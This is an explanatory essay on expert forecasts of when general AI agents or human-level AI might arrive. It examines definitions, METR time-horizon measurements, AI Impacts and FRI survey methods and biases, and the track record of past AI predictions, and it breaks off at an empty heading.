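# Expert opinion as evidence for the near-term feasibility of general AI agents

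## What does it mean to say that general AI agents could be built within ten years?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Probably the best-known claim about the prospects of building it comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He wrote in *Reflections* (January 2025), a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

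Other company leaders and some researchers make similar claims. The fullest version is roughly that people could build general AI agents within about ten years, using principles already known, if someone supplied enough money and computing power. It combines a target (general agents), a premise about knowledge (the principles are already known), a condition about resources, and a time limit, and any one of these could be wrong even if the others are right.

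Altman's sentence contains only the target and the premise about knowledge. His post gives no sum of money, though he remarks that OpenAI's founders had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". It gives no year for building AGI either, only his expectation that "in the next few years, everyone will see what we see". Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, read him as saying that OpenAI had not yet built AGI but knew how to, and that seems right.

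The premise that the principles are already known is vaguer than it looks. Developers now train large neural networks on data and by reinforcement learning (rewarding the network for successful attempts), then run them with tools and long chains of reasoning. Saying that the principles are known means that more of this, plus engineering, will be enough, but the line between engineering and a new principle is unclear. Altman himself describes models that can do complex reasoning as "the next paradigm". If someone had claimed at ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that the principles were already known, whether reasoning models are evidence for or against that claim would depend on whether they count as a refinement or a discovery, and people can classify them either way after the fact.

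The boldest forecasts are now shorter than ten years. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that people who fear a rogue superintelligence used to place it perhaps a decade off and now speak of the next few years, with a few naming 2027. Part of the reason is a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. METR's researchers measured that pace by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is anywhere near right, ten years at the new pace would bring more progress than ten years at the old one.

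### The target: agents, general agents and AGI

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools along the way, whereas a plain chatbot answers a message and stops. In an agent, a language model runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching a website or running a program, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished. A general agent can do this across most kinds of intellectual work, rather than in one field such as programming. Breadth and persistence are separate properties, so a system might answer questions in every field as well as a specialist and still lose track of what it is doing in a month-long project.

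The common measure of persistence is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks (or estimates the time), has the model attempt the same tasks, and calculates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, though the model itself may take twenty minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, often much shorter, and an 80% success rate may still be too low for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

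The human times used to define horizons are mostly estimates for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more. A horizon also describes performance only on a particular set of tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that horizons on the messy work inside those companies are far shorter than benchmark horizons suggest.

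AGI is harder to define. Time reports that OpenAI has historically defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most ...". In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, adopts the definition of an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and Mollick concedes that it therefore excludes most actual jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. OpenAI's definition has no such exclusion. It also requires the system to be autonomous and to outperform humans, whereas Mollick's requires it to match most experts.

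Mollick tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and concluded that it "almost" met his own definition of AGI. He asked it to launch a business that would need no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives about upcoming parks and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in this work. The model also wrote a research paper on company registration fees that he rates above what he'd expect of second-year doctoral students, except that it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. But Mollick stopped the business before it traded, and he says that by a different definition of AGI, an AI that consistently runs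 a business independently, "we are likely not there yet".

A public quarrel that month concerned the same point. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Inc. Russia reports that independent technical checks of the machine-readable proof succeeded, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised it. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without being taught. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026)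 presents LeCun as disputing that such a proof is evidence of superintelligence, though he does not dispute the proof itself.

Some people say that AGI already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there". Both men lead companies that profit from this belief, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The most readily available test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose goals a player must work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. However, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that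 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. Someone who agrees with Brockman would consider the ten-year claim already true, while LeCun would consider it an open question, so a forecast that doesn't define AGI can't resolve their disagreement.

### Could build, will build, will use

"Someone could build a general agent by 2036" is a claim about feasibility, that is, about what would happen under stated conditions. "Someone will build one by 2036" also requires those conditions to be met. For general agents to be in wide use by 2036, they must also be cheap enough, lawful, trusted and worth the trouble of reorganising work around them.

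A little arithmetic shows how far apart the first pair can lie. Write *B* for "someone builds a general agent by the deadline" and *R* for "someone commits adequate resources in time". Then

P(*B*) = P(*B* | *R*) × P(*R*) + P(*B* | not *R*) × P(not *R*)

A feasibility claim is only about P(*B* | *R*), the probability of success given adequate resources. Suppose a researcher thinks success is 80% likely with adequate resources and 5% likely without them, and sees a 50% chance that the resources will be available. Her overall probability of success is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 42.5%. She can, without contradicting herself, tell one interviewer that AGI is 80% likely to be feasible and another that it probably won't arrive in time.

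Altman's post also combines a claim about building AGI with a claim about adoption. Directly after the sentence about knowing how to build AGI, he adds that agents may start to "join the workforce" before the end of 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce. If office agents had disappointed in 2025, that would have been evidence against the adoption claim but almost none against the claim about know-how. Building a system also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company gets to use it. Live Science reports that OpenAI built a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra and then abandoned the rollout.

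### Einsteins, effort and "prosaic" AGI

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took a much gloomier view of what was missing. He said that to succeed, the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects (the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb). Guillén Torres dates the quip to 1978 in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. The joke separates principles from resources more clearly than many serious statements do. McCarthy asked for nearly nine physicists, who stand for ideas nobody has had yet, but for less than a third of the funding of one large government project.

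Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who pursued AGI for years when few others would use the term, thought the field lacked effort rather than geniuses. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", the singularity being the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. In 2009 he told an audience that he had seven years left. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the event live, reported his caveat that it would take ten years "if we really tried". He planned to combine several existing approaches to AGI in one system.

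The ten years ended in 2016 without a singularity, but that doesn't prove Goertzel wrong, because he could fairly answer that nobody had really tried. His caveat specified no budget, headcount or kind of project, so no fact can settle whether the world met it. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A happens and B doesn't, so the claim can't be false if A never happens. In ordinary speech, people mean something stronger, that A would bring about B, but waiting can't refute that either unless A happens.

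A forecast that depends on people really trying can still be tested if the forecaster says beforehand, in dollars or computing power, what would count as really trying. Even before that condition is fully met, the forecast should lose some credibility if spending rises tenfold and measured progress barely responds. Sceptics who say "not without a fundamentally new idea" likewise need to say beforehand what would count as one. Otherwise they can call any technique a new idea once it has worked. Altman's claim is easier to test than Goertzel's was, because companies are now spending on a scale that nobody could in 2006.

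Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), set out a careful version of the idea in 2016. He called it "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that developers build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10%, and thought that if it was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level systems within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036. Part of his case was that learning algorithms with a great deal of data and computation had repeatedly done surprisingly well against approaches that depended on understanding how to think. He argued that if AGI might come from methods researchers could already describe, they could start work on its dangers without waiting for a breakthrough. In January 2025, Altman confidently asserted something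 close to what Christiano had presented about eight years earlier as a possibility worth preparing for.

### What the strongest agents can do in late 2026

Agents can now finish long tasks when a computer can check the answer, but they do much less well when the work calls for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success rates inside OpenAI are lower but rising quickly. OpenAI's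 *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research institute where she works, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) acknowledges that even in mathematics and physics, where November's results were most startling, human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

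## When do AI researchers expect human-level machines, and why do their answers differ by decades?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published its latest large survey of AI researchers in September 2026. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Other researchers on the same mailing list were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2098. The two events are almost the same, so most of the 56-year gap must come from how people answer such questions. This limits the surveys' value as evidence about the ten-year claim.

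### The main surveys and their dates

In an early survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence". The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

AI Impacts also uses the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), but defines it more strictly. It has run the survey four times since 2016, with people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. By its definition, HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption,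 and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Like the ten-year claim, the question is about what machines could do, but it doesn't mention known principles or a level of funding, so respondents have to make their own assumptions about both.

The 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and the 2023 figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it 21 months later as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its website calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports the main results.

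The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, also take part. According to its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP aims to map the full range of views among experts and the public. The eighth wave asked about AGI, and FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the results. FRI defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

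| Survey | When | Who answered | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Experts | High-level machine intelligence (their own, looser definition) | 50% around 2040–2050; 90% by 2075 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | 352 published AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2061 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | 738 published AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2059 |
| ESPAI | October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | HLMI | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2047 |
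| ESPAI | December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP, wave 8 | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |

In the ESPAI rows, the even-odds date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. The expected wait fell even more, from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, because each round starts from a later year. The biggest drop followed the launch of ChatGPT, but AI Impacts also widened its mailing list from two publication venues to six in 2023, so new respondents may account for some of it. AI Impacts found that the wider pool gave similar answers about existential risk, which is mildly reassuring but isn't evidence about dates.

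LEAP's panellists have also come to expect slightly more from AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked them how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

LEAP's experts expect AGI some 15 years after ESPAI's respondents expect HLMI, although the surveys' median years, 2050 and 2042, are only eight years apart. FRI asked LEAP's experts for a year on the assumption that its panel agrees this century that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at around 2057. This is rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. LEAP's date is later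 even though AGI on FRI's definition is an easier target than HLMI in most respects, since it excludes physical work and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a person. LEAP is also the more recent survey, so older data can't explain its later date. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median year, 2047.

### Every task or every occupation

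AI Impacts asks some ESPAI respondents about "full automation of labour" instead of HLMI. It defines full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI.

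The researchers' forecasts reverse this order in every survey, putting full automation decades after HLMI. In 2022 the date by which they gave full automation a 50% chance was 2164, about a century after the date for HLMI. In 2023 it was 2116, against 2047 for HLMI, and in 2024 it was 2098, against 2042. The gap nearly halved in two years, to 56 years. Differences between respondents can't explain it, because AI Impacts assigns people to questions at random.

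According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says that it isn't clear why the gap is so large, and that differences in definition and wording may contribute. The two questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". For example, only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap. In the 2023 round, respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 34.7% on average, and the chance of full automation at 12.3%. For the assumption to explain the whole difference, researchers would have to believe there is about a 65% chance of a catastrophe big enough to stop automation within 20 years, and hardly anyone does.

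The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Respondents in the full-automation group first answer questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does is probably slower to believe that machines could take over every job. "Every task" is more abstract, and it may remind AI researchers of things they already see models do. If that is right, people in both groups seem to work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than report a forecast they had already thought through.

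Readers of articles that cite the 2023 survey rarely see the later date, the one for full automation. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 of these articles and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of the seven gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave both.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asks about timing in two ways. Half of the respondents are given probabilities and asked for years, such as the number of years until HLMI is 50% likely. The other half are given years and asked for probabilities, such as the chance of HLMI within 20 years. Someone with a settled opinion would give matching answers either way.

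Adamczewski published the raw answers from 2023:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years: median (mean) | 10% (18.3%) | 0% (6.0%) |
| Chance within 20 years: median (mean) | 30% (34.7%) | 2% (12.3%) |
| Years until a 10% chance: median | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance: median | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance: median | 50 | 100 |

The survey randomly assigned half the respondents to give years and the other half to give probabilities. The median respondent asked for a year said HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance in that time. The effect is equally clear for the automation of retail sales work. The median respondent giving probabilities put the chance at 50% by 2043, but about 85% of those giving years named an earlier date for that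 50% chance.

Asking "in how many years will this be 90% likely?" implies that it will be 90% likely at some point, whereas a sceptic asked "how likely is this within ten years?" can answer zero, as plenty of respondents did. This difference may partly explain the effect, though AI Impacts' data show only that the effect exists and recurs. The effect matters when comparing surveys, because a survey that asks only for years will tend to find shorter timelines than one that asks only for probabilities.

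### From thousands of answers to one date

AI Impacts calculated ESPAI's 2047 date from respondents' answers, each of which consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three points to show how that person's probability rises over time. It then averages the curves year by year and takes the year in which the average crosses 50%.

Adamczewski redid the 2023 analysis with other choices at each step, and the choice of curve mattered least. AI Impacts had used gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers and so can't generally pass through three points. Most of the fits were acceptable, but some were bad. One respondent had said that an event was 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

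The choice between mean and median matters more. In the raw data, the 15th-percentile, median and 85th-percentile answers for the chance of HLMI within ten years are 0%, 10% and 50%. Three researchers giving those answers would have a mean of 20% and a median of 10%. A minority who give high probabilities raise the mean for the near future, and a minority of doubters lower it for the distant future. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either minority's answers are.

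A mean of probabilities also barely reflects how sceptical the sceptics are. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the mean of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, although the second sceptic's probability is a tenth of the first's. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the raw ESPAI answers, because a single answer of 0% or 100% forces the whole average to that value. He worked out that AI Impacts' method roughly amounts to treating every probability below 10% as 10% and every probability above 90% as 90%. This is sensible if the people who answer 0% are just overconfident, but if they know something, the published curve loses most of that information.

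Adamczewski's decision to treat HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question, and to pool the answers with equal weight, changed the headline forecast most. Pooling the answers and using medians gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts' method applied to HLMI alone gives 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The 20% mark therefore falls either 8 or 25 years after the survey, depending on how the same responses are analysed.

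Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean, so 2073 should not be read as the correct figure and 2047 as an error. He is much surer that any summary should show how far researchers disagree. On his pooled curves, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. This spread overstates the disagreement between people, because some of it comes from the question wording each person saw. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", and the gap between answers about tasks and about occupations makes that hard to dismiss.

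LEAP's experts also disagree about much narrower questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, cites their forecasts of whether AI will solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the panel put the chance at 81%, and the least optimistic quarter at 30%.

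### Who answers, and who doesn't

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The previous round had a response rate of 15%. When Grace (2024) summarised that round in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that 15% was too low to trust, because researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had.

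Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answers this and similar criticisms in the organization's *FAQ*. She says a response rate of around 10% is to be expected for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers got only 4%. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents get $50, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so people strongly worried about it can't be a large part of the sample. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median risk of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as everyone else.

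These are good answers to the criticism Grace faces most often, which is about extinction risk, but they apply less to the dates. Researchers who expect fast progress might be more willing than others to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI progress, and the wording of the invitation would not prevent that. The 2026 review of forecasting methods mentions the possibility that surveys over-represent people who are optimistic about their field.

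There are also signs of bias in the other direction. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. AI Impacts thinks staff at the frontier companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws its list from. These staff are closest to the strongest systems, but they also have a financial interest in the outcome, so having fewer of them in the sample is not entirely a drawback.

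The missing staff probably wouldn't change the result much. If they should have supplied another 6% of the answers, and all of them would have put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 90% while everyone else averaged 30%, including them would raise the average to about 34%. Rewording the question for the people already in the sample changes the average considerably more.

Grace doesn't claim that publishing papers on machine learning makes anyone good at predicting where the field will go. She lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and points out that experts who disagree this much must each be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined judgement could still be good. She defends the survey by arguing that governments and companies are already basing decisions on guesses about AI, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often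 better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also says that the numbers are rough estimates, and more a reason for closer study than something to act on exactly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that nobody can have a track record of predicting AGI's arrival, so forecasters can be judged only on their record with smaller forecasts.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

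There is no agreed way to check whether HLMI, the subject of ESPAI's questions, has arrived, as the current dispute over whether AGI already exists shows. FRI avoids this problem by asking for the chance that, by some date, more than half of its LEAP panel will agree that AGI exists. It can then settle the question by polling the panel.

The drawback is that a panellist must forecast other people's opinions as well as technology. Someone who thinks that AGI will exist in 2038, but that colleagues will take five years to recognise it, should answer 2043. This may partly explain why LEAP's dates are later than ESPAI's, although nobody has measured the effect.

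Such questions are also easy to misread, and FRI itself misreported one in 2025. It had described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later say that each one matched reality best. The average expert answered 23% for the scenario of rapid progress, and FRI's report presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. In November 2025, a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that FRI had never asked for probabilities. FRI then rewrote the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

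An expert who expects, on average, 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario could put the chance of a majority picking it anywhere from 0% to nearly 46%. One expert might be certain that exactly 23% will pick it, which makes the chance of a majority zero. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone picks it and a 77% chance that nobody does. A third might see a 45% chance that 51% of the panel picks it and a 55% chance that nobody does. The expected share is about 23% in all three cases.

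Wladawsky-Berger (2025) had already repeated the wrong version in December, telling his readers that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of the scenario and comparing this with industry leaders' predictions of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. He is right that LEAP's experts expect slower progress than those leaders do, but the 23% figure doesn't show how much slower. The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this problem, because FRI asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

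### The chance within ten years

Ten-year probabilities bear more directly on the claim under examination than even-odds dates do. The 2023 round gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On a straight line between these points the probability rises by two percentage points a year, so it reaches

10% + 40% × (2033 − 2027) / (2047 − 2027) = 22%

by 2033, ten years after the survey. Adamczewski's figures allow a small refinement, because they put the 20% mark at 2031, where the straight line has only 18%. Drawing the line from there to 2047 gives about 24% by 2033 and 29% by 2036.

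In the raw answers, which provide a check, respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI within ten years at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%. Among those who gave years, the median was 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, and a straight line between those points gives about 23% at ten years. In 2023, then, researchers gave HLMI roughly a 10% to 25% chance of arriving within ten years. For full automation of labour within ten years, the average probability was 6% and the median was zero.

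The 2024 round moved the 50% date for HLMI to 2042. The effect on the ten-year figure depends on the rest of the curve. If the curve kept its 2023 shape but reached 50% after 18 years instead of 24, it would pass 20% in 2030 and 35% in 2036. This estimate relies on a single published point, so the true ten-year figure could easily be five percentage points higher or lower. For LEAP's AGI, multiplying the two medians gives 20% by 2039, or about 15% by 2036 if the probability builds up evenly from 2026.

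The surveys support probabilities from under 10% to about 35% that the milestones they ask about will be reached by 2036, and the choice of question affects the estimate more than anything known about the respondents. The surveys don't show that AI researchers as a group expect human-level machines within ten years, or that they rule them out. In the 2023 round, roughly one in seven of those who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 50% or more.

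### Questions closer to general agents

All these targets are harder than the one in the ten-year claim, which requires only competence across most intellectual work. HLMI covers every task, including physical work such as plumbing and nursing. A system that ran most office projects competently but couldn't do plumbing would be a general agent, yet it would fall far short of HLMI. FRI's definition of AGI excludes physical work but still requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every remaining occupation.

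Any system that meets the definition of HLMI could also do what a general agent does, so general agents by 2036 must be at least as likely as HLMI by 2036. Taken at face value, the HLMI forecasts therefore give a minimum probability for general agents. But researchers broke the same kind of rule when they put full automation decades after HLMI, so we can't assume they would have followed it if asked directly about general agents.

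Some survey items describe parts of what a general agent would do. In the 2023 round, researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment-processing website from scratch on its own. They gave the same odds that one could, on its own, download a large language model and train it further for a new purpose. Both tasks require persistence and tool use, but both are programming, so they test very little of an agent's breadth. The same limitation applies to a LEAP question about when a model's 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks will reach eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

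Researchers' forecasts for the next ten years may therefore depend a good deal on how demanding the milestone is, and a small recent poll is consistent with this. Cybernews, a technology news outlet, surveyed 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. This definition is much closer to a general agent than HLMI is. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of respondents said that such AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought it already exists or expected it within five years, while only 3.9% said that it can't be built.

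The lower bar probably isn't the only reason for such early dates. The poll came nearly two years after the latest ESPAI round, and it included people whose only publications were preprints, which may not have been reviewed. With 103 respondents, chance alone could shift the 66% by about nine points. The 66% is also a share of people, not the probability of AGI within five years, just as LEAP's 23% is not the probability of rapid progress. A researcher who thinks AGI by 2031 is slightly more likely than not counts towards the 66% as much as one who is certain.

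## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The best-known early forecasts predicted human-level AI by dates that passed decades ago. Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, at least as measured by test scores. Taken alone, the early record would be a reason to dismiss the ten-year claim, while the recent record might make the claim seem too cautious.

### Simon and Minsky

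Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Like HLMI, this includes physical work and concerns capability rather than adoption, so slow adoption doesn't explain why the forecast failed. By 1985 machines could do very little of what people do. Simon had also been too optimistic in 1958, when he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would win the world chess championship and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

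Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. People usually cite the second forecast because it is so precise, but Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. He certainly made the first forecast, which also failed on any ordinary reading of "a generation", although "substantially" leaves some room for argument.

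Simon and Minsky may not have spoken for their field. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s. His results suggest that most of them didn't expect human-level machines for at least four decades, and none were built in that time. Few people remember the survey, probably because cautious forecasts are less memorable than bold ones.

### A hundred or so predictions, and a spreadsheet error

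Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, gathered by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor had given a range. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a predictor's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their career.

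Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They attributed the experts' poor record mainly to a lack of feedback, since people who predict when human-level AI will arrive may never find out whether they were right, unlike weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained.

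Their most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column they took to identify experts actually recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible methods. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three other people therefore appeared as experts in some rows and non-experts in others. Both authors accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field:

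| Predictor | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. The table can't show that AGI researchers knew more, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

The wide spread of dates doesn't depend on who counts as an expert, so the correction doesn't affect it. The spread means many individual predictions must be wrong, though as AI Impacts points out, the combined distribution could still be informative. The paper's comparison with failed predictions is weaker. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. But a prediction made in 1970 could only have failed by 2012 if it named a date within 42 years, so the failed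 predictions were bound to be concentrated among those naming dates soon after they were made.

In a later paper, they and a third author examined five famous cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong lists the paper's main lessons, among them that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

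### The cautious reports of 2016

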